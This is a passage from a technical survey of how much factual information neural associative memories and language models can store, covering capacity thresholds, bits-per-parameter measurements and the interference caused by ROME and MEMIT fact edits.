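When d is large, a matrix that retrieves every fact almost certainly exists below this load and almost certainly doesn't exist above it. For the Hebbian rule, the threshold is 1/8. With d = 1,000, and so a million weights, the best weights can store roughly 46,500 facts, or one for every 22 weights, and the Hebbian rule can store roughly 13,200, or one for every 76.

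The logarithm appears because the correct answer must outscore every wrong one. Under the Hebbian rule, with keys and values of length about 1, the correct answer scores about 1, and each wrong answer has a random score with a standard deviation of about √p/d. The largest of p such scores is about √(2 ln p) standard deviations above zero. Setting this largest wrong score, √(2 ln p)·√p/d, equal to the correct score of 1 gives p ln p / d² = 1/2. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) studies a related memory in which answers don't compete, and the output only has to point far enough towards the right vector. Its capacity has no logarithm. With no margin it holds two associations per weight, the same as a single perceptron, and for larger margins the capacity again follows Gardner's formula.

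Giorlandino and colleagues derived the threshold of 1/2 from a simplified model. In the original problem, all keys share one list of possible answers, so the constraints depend on one another in ways that are hard to analyse. The simplified model gives each key its own independent list of wrong answers. A random matrix then gets one fact right with probability 1/p, and all p facts with probability p^(−p), which is e^(−p ln p). Comparing p ln p with the number of adjustable weights, d², suggests that solvability depends on p ln p / d², and a calculation in Gardner's style gives the exact threshold. In experiments, the original and simplified problems became unsolvable at indistinguishable loads.

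These thresholds are exact only in the limit of very large d, and memories of realistic size approach the limit slowly. The corrections shrink roughly as 1/ln p, and p has to grow enormously before ln p becomes large. At the sizes that Giorlandino and colleagues tested, trained matrices stored more facts than the limiting formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more accurate formula,

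d² = p(2 ln p − 3 ln ln p)

and their simulations fit it well: where it predicts a slope of −3, they measured −2.97. For d = 1,000 it gives about 66,700 facts instead of 46,500, so the simpler figure is good only as an order of magnitude.

Giorlandino and colleagues also limited the rank of the matrix, which amounts to passing the key through a narrower middle layer. In the simplified model, halving the rank from d to d/2 lowers the threshold only from 0.5 to about 0.46, while a rank of d/4 lowers it to 0.31. They proved that the original problem can reach the same loads, but it is not yet known whether it can exceed them.

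An overloaded memory of this kind can give a wrong answer while still ranking the right one above almost all the alternatives. Barnfield and colleagues studied loads at which p is a fixed fraction of d², too many facts for every right answer to rank first, and asked when the right answer still ranks near the top. They required its score to beat the average of the strongest competitors, say the top 1%, which guarantees that the right answer is in the top 1%. Gardner's formula again gives the largest load, with κ equal to the average of the top 1% of standard normal numbers, about 2.67. For d = 1,000 this is roughly 123,000 facts, and for nearly all of them the right answer is among the top 1,230 or so.

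### How the best weights reach four times the Hebbian limit

The factor of four between 1/8 and 1/2 comes from a small number of facts whose correct scores are low by chance. Under the Hebbian rule, correct scores average d/√p in units of the competitors' standard deviation, and they too vary with a standard deviation of about 1. At 13,200 facts and d = 1,000, the average is 8.7, well above the strongest competitor for a typical key, which reaches about 4.4. But the lowest of the 13,200 correct scores is about 4.4 below the average, at 4.3, roughly the same as the strongest competitor. With 20,000 facts, the Hebbian rule would still answer more than 99% correctly but get dozens wrong.

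Barnfield and colleagues used this to prove that a threshold of 1/2 is achievable. They store all the facts with the Hebbian rule in most of the d coordinates and reserve the rest. Then, for each fact whose margin is too small, they add an outer product of its value and key in the reserved coordinates, just large enough to lift the margin. Since few facts need correcting, the corrections cause little crosstalk with one another. The construction isn't practical at realistic sizes, because the reserved share shrinks extremely slowly. For 46,500 facts, their formula would reserve about three quarters of the coordinates.

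To prove that no matrix can do better, they rewrote each comparison between a right answer i and a wrong answer j as a matrix, (uᵢ − uⱼ)kᵢᵀ. A matrix W that gets every comparison right must have a positive inner product with each of these matrices. Above the threshold, some combination of them with positive coefficients equals zero. The inner product of W with that combination would have to be both positive and zero, so no such W exists.

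As in Gardner's problem, the best weights gain capacity by removing the variation in correct scores between facts. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with d = 150 at several loads and plotted all the scores. The scores of wrong answers kept the bell-shaped distribution they would have had under random weights, while training moved the correct scores into the right tail of that distribution. Their theory predicts that below capacity the correct scores gather closely around a value just high enough to beat the strongest competitor. At 46,500 facts and d = 1,000, this value is about 4.6. Correct scores under the Hebbian rule would also average 4.6, but with a standard deviation of 1, so the rule would lose roughly half the facts.

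As the load rises, the range of weights that work also narrows. These solutions form a convex cone, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking. Well below capacity, the cone is wide, and two solutions picked at random can differ greatly. As p ln p / d² approaches 1/2, Gardner's q approaches 1 and the cone narrows to almost a single direction.

### From one matrix to a whole MLP

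An MLP differs from a single matrix because its first stage computes the keys. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, analyse the gated MLPs of modern language models, whose first stage multiplies two sets of middle units together. Let kᵢ be the resulting key for fact i, the vector that enters the second matrix. If the second matrix is Hebbian, the margin of fact i over a wrong answer j is

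(vᵢ − vⱼ)·vᵢ (kᵢ·kᵢ) + Σₜ≠ᵢ (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vₜ (kₜ·kᵢ)

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the crosstalk. Every other fact t contributes to the crosstalk according to how its key overlaps with key i and how its value overlaps with the difference between the two answers. A fact does harm only if both overlaps are substantial and their signs are unfavourable.

This applies beyond Hebbian memories, because Garcia and colleagues show that every MLP becomes one after whitening, which rescales the keys so that they have equal spread in all directions. If you take any MLP's outputs for a list of inputs and store each output with its whitened key by the Hebbian rule, you get exactly the original MLP. This algebraic identity holds however the weights were trained, as long as the keys vary in every direction, so it doesn't show that training follows a Hebbian rule. Whitening reduces crosstalk,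 as the matrix inverse does in the projection rule, but it can't remove all of it when there are more keys than dimensions.

Garcia and colleagues then built an MLP with a random first stage and a Hebbian second matrix. With m middle units and p facts, random keys and values give a smallest margin of at least

1 − C√(p ln p / (md))

where C is a constant. The margin stays positive if md, and with it the number of parameters, grows in proportion to p ln p. No design can do better than this, apart from the constant, if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits: choosing one of p answers for each of p facts takes p log₂ p bits. (How many bits trained models really store per parameter is a separate, empirical question.) Training does improve on the constant. Even the best of their constructed MLPs needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as one trained by gradient descent to hold the same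 facts.

Real keys and values aren't spread out at random, and Garcia and colleagues measure the effect of this with three factors. Key crowding is the total overlap of a key with all the others, compared with what random keys would have. Value crowding is the corresponding figure for the answers. The third factor measures whether the two coincide, so that the facts a key activates by mistake are also the ones whose answers are easiest to confuse with its own. The number of parameters needed grows with the square of the product of these factors. If crowding doubles the crosstalk relative to the signal, the MLP needs four times as many parameters to store the same facts. In their tests with artificially crowded vectors, the measured margins followed this prediction closely. Whitening the keys reduces key crowding.

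Inside a transformer, the margin must be large enough to withstand noise from attention, which supplies the MLP's input and never isolates the subject perfectly from the surrounding text. Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences that hid one key among meaningless tokens. They placed MLPs of different widths behind an attention layer and measured how often the whole block's output was correct. An MLP stored all the facts as soon as its smallest margin was above zero, but the block was reliable only when the margin was clearly larger. The noise from attention grew with the number of meaningless tokens. A layer's useful capacity is therefore somewhat lower than its nominal capacity, for the same reason that Gardner's limit falls as κ rises. These experiments used one-layer transformers and synthetic facts, so they don't measure the margins of a large pretrained model.

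### A solution can exist where a patch fails

An edit replaces one answer and leaves the number of facts unchanged, so it doesn't increase the load. If a layer is below capacity before the edit, some setting of its weights almost certainly stores the edited set of facts too. But a small change to the old weights may not reach such a setting.

Two keys are enough to show the difference. Suppose that (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both lead to Paris, and an edit should move only the first to Rome. Let D be the vector whose dot product with a key gives Rome's score minus Paris's. If D = (−1, −0.5), both keys give −1, so both answers are Paris. The simplest patch adds twice the first key to D, making it (1, −0.5). The first key now gives 1, as intended, but the second gives 0.2 and switches to Rome too. D = (1, −2) would satisfy both facts, giving 1 for the first key and −1 for the second. Getting there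 from the original D takes a step of (2, −1.5), which is at right angles to the second key. This step is twice the corrected vector that the projection rule would use.

Such a step isn't possible in a crowded layer, because with 46,500 keys in 1,000 dimensions, no direction is at right angles to all the keys whose facts should stay the same. A patch made of one outer product has about 2,000 adjustable numbers, against a million in the matrix, and it has to preserve about two billion comparisons between right and wrong answers. When the load is low, most of those comparisons have margin to spare and the patch will probably succeed. Near capacity, even the best weights give nearly every fact only a small margin, and the cone of solutions is so narrow that a short step in the wrong direction leaves it.

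Retraining the matrix on the complete list of facts would find the new solution, because the set of solutions is convex, but someone editing a language model doesn't have that list. Mézard's analysis suggests that a good edit would mainly need to account for the facts closest to losing their margin, but finding them also requires knowing what the layer stores. The repair step of Barnfield and colleagues shows that outer-product patches can work when they correct a small share of the facts and coordinates have been kept free for them, but training doesn't set aside coordinates for future edits.

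The capacity results address whether solutions exist, not how to get from one to another, so this argument about editing is an inference from them and doesn't prove that small patches must fail at any particular load. Garcia and colleagues avoided the difficulty in a small transformer by replacing the whole MLP with one that held the new facts.

### What random facts leave out

The thresholds of 1/2 and 1/8 assume that keys and values are random and independent of one another. If the vectors only have more spread in some directions than in others, the matrix can undo the rescaling, and Giorlandino and colleagues note that the capacity of the best weights stays the same. But similar people or neighbouring towns probably have similar keys, and this clustering reduces the margins of the facts that someone would expect an edit to disturb.

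The theory for single matrices also assumes that each key has a different answer, but many facts share an answer, such as the birthplace of the thousands of people born in Paris. In the margin formula, a fact with an overlapping key and the same answer adds to the signal instead of reducing it. Facts about similar subjects with the same answer can therefore reinforce one another, and an edit to one has to overcome the reinforcement from the others.

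Regularities also reduce the storage that real facts need. A model that has learned that people born in Paris usually speak French doesn't need to store each person's language separately, whereas random facts have no such patterns. But a real value carries several properties of its subject at once, and each must score higher than the alternatives when a prompt asks for it. Trained models also adjust their keys and values during training, which could spread crowded facts further apart than the fixed random vectors of the theory. Some of these differences raise capacity and others lower it, so 46,500 facts is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a real layer of that size.

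## How many facts trained language models hold

Choosing the right answer from 46,500 possibilities takes more information than choosing between two, so researchers who measure the capacity of trained models usually count bits rather than facts. Picking one of D equally likely answers takes log₂ D bits: 1 bit for yes or no, 7.6 bits for one of 200 cities. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, it still lacks log₂(1/p) bits, so the amount it has stored is

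log₂ D − log₂(1/p)

A model that gives the right city a probability of 1/2 has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits, and a model that gives all 200 cities equal probability has stored none. The capacity in bits per parameter is the total number of bits stored over all facts, divided by the number of parameters. In these units, the threshold that Barnfield and colleagues proved for a single large matrix is about 0.72 bits per weight, and the Hebbian threshold is 0.18.

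### Two bits or 3.6

The method works only if the model can't predict the answers without having learned them, so the experiments use invented data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made up biographies of up to 20 million people. Each person has a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Together with the pronoun, these hold 47.6 bits of information, and the name adds a few more. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on these biographies. Each fact appeared 1,000 times in a model's training, nearly always in a differently worded biography.

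The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter regardless of the number of people, and no model stored more than 2.3. At that rate, one person's facts take up roughly 25 parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the best figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half, so most of this knowledge was usable. Only models at the capacity limit did noticeably worse on this test.

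The network's design had surprisingly little effect on capacity. After 1,000 exposures, models without any MLPs stored about as much per parameter as ordinary ones, so attention layers can hold facts too, though after 100 exposures these models stored over a third less. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training left capacity unchanged, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. In models near their limit, removing the last layer could destroy much more than its proportional share of the knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li mention this test only briefly, but it suggests that a nearly full model spreads its facts over several layers, which would make it harder to change a fact cleanly by editing just one layer.

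Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure. They define how much of a text a model has memorized as the number of bits saved by using the model to compress the text. Their data were sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704, and there are no general patterns to learn.

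Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these sequences. The number of bits a model memorized grew with the dataset up to a ceiling, which more data did not raise. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across models, it averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, and their overall estimate is 3.6. Doubling the precision of the weights increased capacity by less than 10%.

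The experiments differ in several ways that would make the figure for random sequences higher. Models trained on random sequences only had to memorize, whereas the biography models also needed weights for English grammar and for 50 ways of phrasing each attribute, which the count of 2 bits leaves out. The biography models also had to recall a fact from a name in a new sentence, rather than continue a sequence they had already seen. Morris and colleagues also trained their models for much longer. They ran a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model with 36,000 sequences to learn saw each one more than 50,000 times. Neither paper tests how much each difference contributes. For facts that a model must recall in varied wording, 2 bits is probably the better guide.

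### Smaller models and random facts

Two experiments from 2026 show how much these figures depend on the training and on what one counts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn N random triples without a single error. They used three relations and up to 16,640 entities, gave each entity its own token, tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. The smallest width d grew only with the logarithm of N:

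d ≈ 2.76 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.1

For 49,920 triples, a width of about 19 was enough. At that width, the attention and MLP layers together had only 4,617 parameters, or less than one for every 10 facts. This count leaves out the vector that each new entity added, and for the largest dataset these vectors made up 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets of 1,560 triples or more.

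They suggest that language models may hold substantially more information than earlier estimates indicate. Their total of about 2 bits gives little support for this, because an ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary and doesn't gain a vector for each new person or town. Their point about training is more convincing. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the required width grew much faster, roughly as N to the power of 0.75. A low measured capacity can therefore result from poor training rather than a lack of room.

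Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter with random labels and the compression method of Morris and colleagues. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. They trained them with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both make memorization harder. The figure is best read as the capacity of these models under this training.

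| Study | What the models stored | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 1–500 million | 2–2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1–500 million | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 0.1–20 million | 3.5–3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | up to 0.3 million | 2.0–2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, strong weight decay | 5,500–21,000 | about 0.8 |

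Song and Ye also found that memorization time grew exponentially with the share of a model's capacity that the data would fill. By their fitted formula, a model needs about 37 passes through the data to fill a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 to fill half. If larger models behave similarly, filling the last part of their capacity would take a very long time.

### Are deployed models full?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate contain no more than 20.5 billion words. At that length, the text would have to average less than about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, a density they didn't measure. Their sample biography has 48 bits in 54 words, and at that rate Wikipedia and the textbooks would hold about 18 billion bits.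 Ordinary prose is probably more repetitive than these biographies, so their estimate is plausible, but only as an order of magnitude.

But language models train on far more than Wikipedia and textbooks. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of the training set, so it can't have memorized most of the text word for word. It's harder to tell whether it lacks room for the facts, because the same facts and phrases recur throughout the text.

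A better comparison would be with a list of distinct facts, such as Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. Basareh and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all of it. They object that the measurements behind this estimate used only 50 to 200 passes through the data, although Lu and colleagues' own analysis indicated that capacity levels off at around 1,000. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, going from 100 to 1,000 exposures doubled the capacity. A similar doubling here would lower the estimate to about half a trillion parameters, which is still about 70 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. The Wikidata estimate doesn't contradict the one for encyclopedias and textbooks, because Wikidata covers vastly more subjects.

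Nobody can directly count the bits of knowledge a deployed model stores, because nobody knows exactly which facts its training text contained or how often. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) instead tested models' knowledge with 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research field of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning test scores at a given size have risen quickly. For models that use only part of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use.

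Li then used the relationship to estimate, from their scores, the sizes of models whose makers keep them secret. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The method underestimates models that often refuse to answer. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.3 trillion parameters and its successor Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, probably because the later model refuses more often. Some of the link between score and size also comes from how Li selected the questions. Li sorted them by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

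Still, a link this strong across 19 developers suggests that size limits how many obscure facts a model knows, though this could happen without any model being full. Larger models also memorize faster, so they may learn a rare fact from a few mentions when a smaller model would miss it despite having plenty of free space. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even models with space left can store far less knowledge when the training text includes a lot of other material. In their experiment, seven eighths of the text consisted of biographies of other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than without this extra text, although they had learned almost nothing from the extra text itself. Marking the useful biographies with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

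Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text. Once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about individual passages and became better at predicting text it hadn't seen. This suggests that a model trained on far more data than it can memorize uses its capacity for shared patterns. However, they note that language models stay useful in many ways when their weights are rounded to fewer than 2 bits each. Such a model can't hold 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, though it may have lost many rare facts. Deployed models have probably filled much of the capacity that their training allowed them to use, but that is less than the same weights could hold if every fact appeared a thousand times in training.

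### Why a count of bits doesn't settle interference

Knowing exactly how many bits a model stores would not be enough to predict how much an edit to one fact changes another. Capacity is a total over all facts, while crosstalk between two facts depends on how much their keys overlap. Suppose a memory with 1,000-dimensional keys holds only two facts, about two brothers whose keys have an overlap of 0.9. Although the memory is almost empty, a change along the first brother's key changes the output for the second by 90% as much. If the memory instead held 46,500 random keys, close to its limit, two keys would typically overlap by only about 0.03, so an edit to one fact would change another by about 3% as much. Edits to the fuller memory can still cause errors because its margins are small.

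Training doesn't necessarily separate such keys, even when the model has plenty of free space. Once the model gets both brothers' answers right by a comfortable margin, separating their keys further hardly improves its predictions. Researchers therefore need to measure the overlap in real models rather than infer it from model size.

In one experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of triples at 9,216 and varied the numbers of entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the transformer needed a width of 45. The two networks stored similar amounts per parameter, about 2.2 bits in the first and 1.8 in the second, counting all parameters. But in the first network each entity is the subject of one fact and, on average, the object of one other. In the second it is the subject of 96 facts and the object of about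 96 more, so a change to one entity's vector could affect nearly 200 facts instead of two.

### Rules and exceptions in one network

Overlap is also useful, because it lets a model apply what it has learned from some examples to others. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) ask how a network can do this and still remember exceptions. In their model, each training example is a random vector x with d entries and a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a rule, the sign of w·x for some fixed vector w. The remaining fraction ε of examples have random labels, and these examples are the facts. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts. The network must learn the rule well enough to label new examples and also recall the random labels. With only facts (ε = 1), this becomes Gardner's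 capacity problem.

A perceptron can't learn both the rule and the facts well. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get only half of the facts right, by chance, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule. Any change to its weights that fits the facts better also makes it fit the rule worse.

A wider network can avoid most of this conflict. Farné and colleagues analysed networks with a fixed, random first layer and a trained output layer. When such a network is very wide, the influence of a training example on its answer for another input depends on the overlap ρ between the two, and in their theory it behaves like

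K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where μ₁ and μ⋆ are constants set by the nonlinear function in the first layer. Through the ρ term, many examples with small overlaps add up to the rule. The ρ² term has almost no effect on other examples. With 1,000 dimensions, two random examples have an overlap of about 0.03, whose square is 0.001, while an example's overlap with itself is 1. The network can therefore use this term to correct its answer for one exception and leave its other answers nearly unchanged.

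The best balance depends on how many facts there are. For networks that minimize the squared error, Farné and colleagues derived it exactly:

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 1.45 when 20% are. At this balance, the network recalls every fact and labels new examples as well as any network of this type can. With a weaker ρ² term, the network can learn the rule equally well only by forgetting some facts, and with a stronger one, it keeps the facts but learns the rule less well. Even at the best balance, the error on new examples falls only as the inverse square root of the amount of data, while an ideal learner's error falls as the inverse of the amount of data.

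To test whether trained first layers behave similarly, they used 6,144 photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. They trained each network, froze everything except its output layer, and refitted that layer with different penalties on large weights. With random, untrained features, the network failed to recall the labels of a substantial fraction of the cars at the penalty that worked best for new cats and dogs. A trained four-layer network recalled every car's label at its best penalty. This is encouraging, but cars look quite unlike cats and dogs, which probably makes them easier to keep apart. In a language model, facts that are exceptions to a rule often concern the same people and places as the rule.

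A network with spare capacity may still not store each fact separately. Song and Ye trained small transformers on half of all possible division problems in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach a fixed prime number. Some of the models had enough capacity, by Song and Ye's estimate, to memorize every answer, but learned the general rule without memorizing the answers first. Basareh and colleagues found that their transformers needed less width when some triples followed from others, for instance when every relation held in both directions, so these networks didn't store each triple independently.

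How a model arrives at an answer should affect whether editing that answer changes others. If the model says that a person born in Paris speaks French only because most people born there do, it has no separate record of that person's language to replace. The edit then has to create an exception, or it will weaken the rule for everyone else born there. If the model has already stored the person's language as an exception, an edit could replace that record and leave the rule alone.

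## What one edit does to every other key in the layer

ROME changes a fact by adding a single outer product to the second MLP matrix of one layer. This change is simple enough that we can calculate how far it moves the value of every other key the matrix receives.

### Deriving the update

Meng and colleagues first chose a layer, using causal tracing results averaged over many facts, and then used that layer for every edit. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, this is layer 6. W denotes the second MLP matrix of that layer.

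The second step is to find the key of the edit, kₑ. When the model processes the subject's name, a vector k enters W at the name's last token. Words before the name alter this vector slightly, so ROME puts the name after 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens each and averages the resulting vectors to get kₑ.

The third step is to find the new value, vₑ. ROME keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the layer's output at that token until the model completes the prompt with the new object. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the originals.

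The last step is to find a matrix Ŵ that returns vₑ for kₑ and otherwise behaves as much like the old one as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already stored in the layer, and the columns of V their values. The problem is to

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖²  subject to  Ŵkₑ = vₑ

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, give the solution line by line. They assume that the old matrix W already minimizes the same error without the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

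WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The constraint adds an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier), and the condition for the new matrix is

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkₑᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, which is convenient because nobody knows the stored values of a trained model. With C = KKᵀ, this leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkₑᵀ, and so

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ

Requiring that Ŵkₑ = vₑ then determines the multiplier:

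Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

Nobody knows K either, but the formula depends on K only through C, which summarizes how the keys overlap. ROME estimates C once from a sample of Wikipedia text. The scale of C doesn't matter, because any constant factor cancels.

A network trained to predict text probably doesn't end up with a W that minimizes this squared error, but the result doesn't depend on it. The same formula gives the change ΔW that makes the edit with the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the old keys, ‖ΔWK‖². ROME therefore keeps the layer's current outputs for those keys, whatever they are, as close to unchanged as possible by this measure. But the measure ignores margins, so a shift that flips a fragile fact counts no more than an equal shift to a secure one.

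MEMIT, Meng and colleagues' version of this method for making many edits at once, replaces the strict constraint with a trade-off between errors on the new pairs and errors on the old ones. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, starting from the lowest, and each layer supplies an equal share of the change still needed. MEMIT recomputes the keys at each layer because changing one layer alters the input to the next. For a single fact, the change to each layer is again an outer product with C⁻¹kₑ, so the analysis below applies to each of these layers too.

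### The share that reaches another key

Multiplying ROME's change by another key kⱼ gives the shift in that key's value:

ΔWkⱼ = p(kₑ, kⱼ) δ,  with δ = vₑ − Wkₑ and p(kₑ, kⱼ) = kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

The vector δ is the edited fact's new value minus its old one. The number p is the share of δ that the edit also adds to the other key's value. For the edited key, p is 1. Without C⁻¹, and with keys of length 1, p would be the dot product kₑ·kⱼ, as in Hebbian crosstalk.

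C⁻¹ whitens the keys, so p is the dot product of the whitened keys C^(−1/2)kₑ and C^(−1/2)kⱼ, divided by the squared length of the first. Whitening shrinks the directions that many keys share, such as the common positive component that causes so much crosstalk in biased Hopfield patterns. As a result, p mostly measures overlap in directions that few other keys use. Because of the division, p also depends on which of the two facts is edited. Editing the fact with the shorter whitened key disturbs the other fact more than the reverse edit would.

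After n edits to the same layer, Hu and colleagues show, the shifts simply add up:

total shift of fact j = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ,  with i running from 1 to n

Here kᵢ is the key of the i-th edit, and δᵢ is the change that edit made to the value then stored for that key. All n edits affect a fact the model learned in training, but only later edits affect a fact that an edit inserted, so interference is greatest for the earliest edits. The sum is exact for the layer's output if all the edits are in that layer, because the keys depend only on parts of the network before W.

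Suppose that an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and that the model also answers Paris for three other subjects. Let the scores be natural logarithms of probabilities, and let Paris lead Rome by 4 for all four subjects, which makes Paris about 55 times as likely. If the editor wants Rome to lead by 6 for the Eiffel Tower, δ has to shift the balance by 10. If later layers pass the change on in proportion, the other three subjects shift as follows:

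| Overlap p | Shift towards Rome | Paris's remaining lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Paris |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | Paris |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | −5.5 | Rome |

Only the neighbour with an overlap of 0.95 flips, because it is the only one above the threshold, which is the margin divided by the size of the edit, or 4/10 = 0.4. The neighbour at 0.3 still gives the right answer but has lost three quarters of its margin, and a second edit like the first would flip it. A smaller edit does less harm. If Rome only had to lead by 1, δ would have a size of 5, and the threshold would rise to 0.8.

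Generalisation also depends on p. In a new context, the Eiffel Tower's key differs a little from the average key kₑ, and p is the share of the edit that still takes effect there. A good edit needs p to be near 1 in every context that mentions the subject and near 0 for every other subject.

### Why other values have to change

No edit can achieve a p of exactly 0 for all other keys if those keys span the key space. Suppose that k₁, …, kₘ span it, so that any vector q is a weighted sum a₁k₁ + … + aₘkₘ. If a change ΔW leaves all their outputs as they were, then ΔWkᵢ = 0 for each of them, and therefore

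ΔWq = a₁ΔWk₁ + … + aₘΔWkₘ = 0

for every q. Only the zero matrix does this, so W hasn't changed and there is no edit.

In two dimensions, the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) span the space, and they add up to 1.2 times the key (1, 0). If an edit changes the value of (1, 0) by δ, the changes to the other two values must therefore add up to 1.2δ. The edit can leave one of those values unchanged if the other changes by the full 1.2δ, but it can't leave both unchanged.

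The same holds for ROME on a large scale. Its formula requires C to be invertible, which it is only if the sampled keys span the space. In the 16-layer transformer that Geva and colleagues analysed, the keys have 4,096 entries. CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues released with ROME, contains 20,391 subjects. After any nonzero change to W, the keys whose values stay the same all lie in a subspace with fewer than 4,096 dimensions. If the subjects' keys are in general position, that subspace contains at most 4,095 of them, so the values of at least 16,296 subjects change, including the edited one.

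We can also calculate how much the outputs for other keys must change. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over the sampled text. The average of p² over the sampled keys is 1/(kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ). The denominator depends on the edited key kₑ, but its average over the sampled keys is the trace of C⁻¹C, which is the number of dimensions. For a typical key with 4,096 entries, the root-mean-square overlap is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. ROME minimizes the total squared change in the outputs for the sampled keys, so no other change to W can make the same edit with a smaller total.

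In the Eiffel Tower example, an overlap of 0.016 shifts a fact's balance by 0.16, while its margin is 4. A single edit therefore slightly reduces many margins but flips a fact only if the overlap is far larger than usual. Over many edits, the shifts from typical overlaps can also add up. If each edit randomly shifted a fact's balance up or down by 0.16, the total shift would typically reach 4 after about 650 edits. Hu and colleagues describe the interference as accumulating linearly, which would be much faster but would require successive edits to keep shifting the balance in the same direction.

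Real keys vary very little in some directions, and null-space editing confines its changes to those directions. This can keep the disturbance to the sampled keys very small, but only if the edited key has a usable component in the same directions.

### Overlaps in eleven models

A single edit is mainly a risk to facts with unusually large overlaps, so the number of such facts matters. Hu and colleagues measured overlaps in eleven models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama 2, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 128 facts from CounterFact that every model completed correctly, took the key at the last token of each subject, and calculated p for every pair of facts in every layer.

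The overlaps centred on zero in all the models. Most pairs of keys were close to a right angle after whitening, but a few overlapped far more than a bell curve would predict. Hu and colleagues summarized this with the kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Within each of the three families, larger models tended to have higher kurtosis, and in the plotted examples their overlaps lay closer to zero. Network design also made a difference, since the Llama 2 models had low kurtosis for their size. Within a model, early layers generally had higher kurtosis than later ones.

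Hu and colleagues think the models tend to store facts at right angles but lack the room to do so completely. The peak at zero is weak evidence for this, because whitening would produce much of it anyway. For the text used to estimate C, whitening fixes the typical overlap at about one over the square root of the number of dimensions. Larger models have more dimensions, so their typical overlaps would be smaller even if training did nothing to separate the keys. In the last layers of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after whitening but not before.

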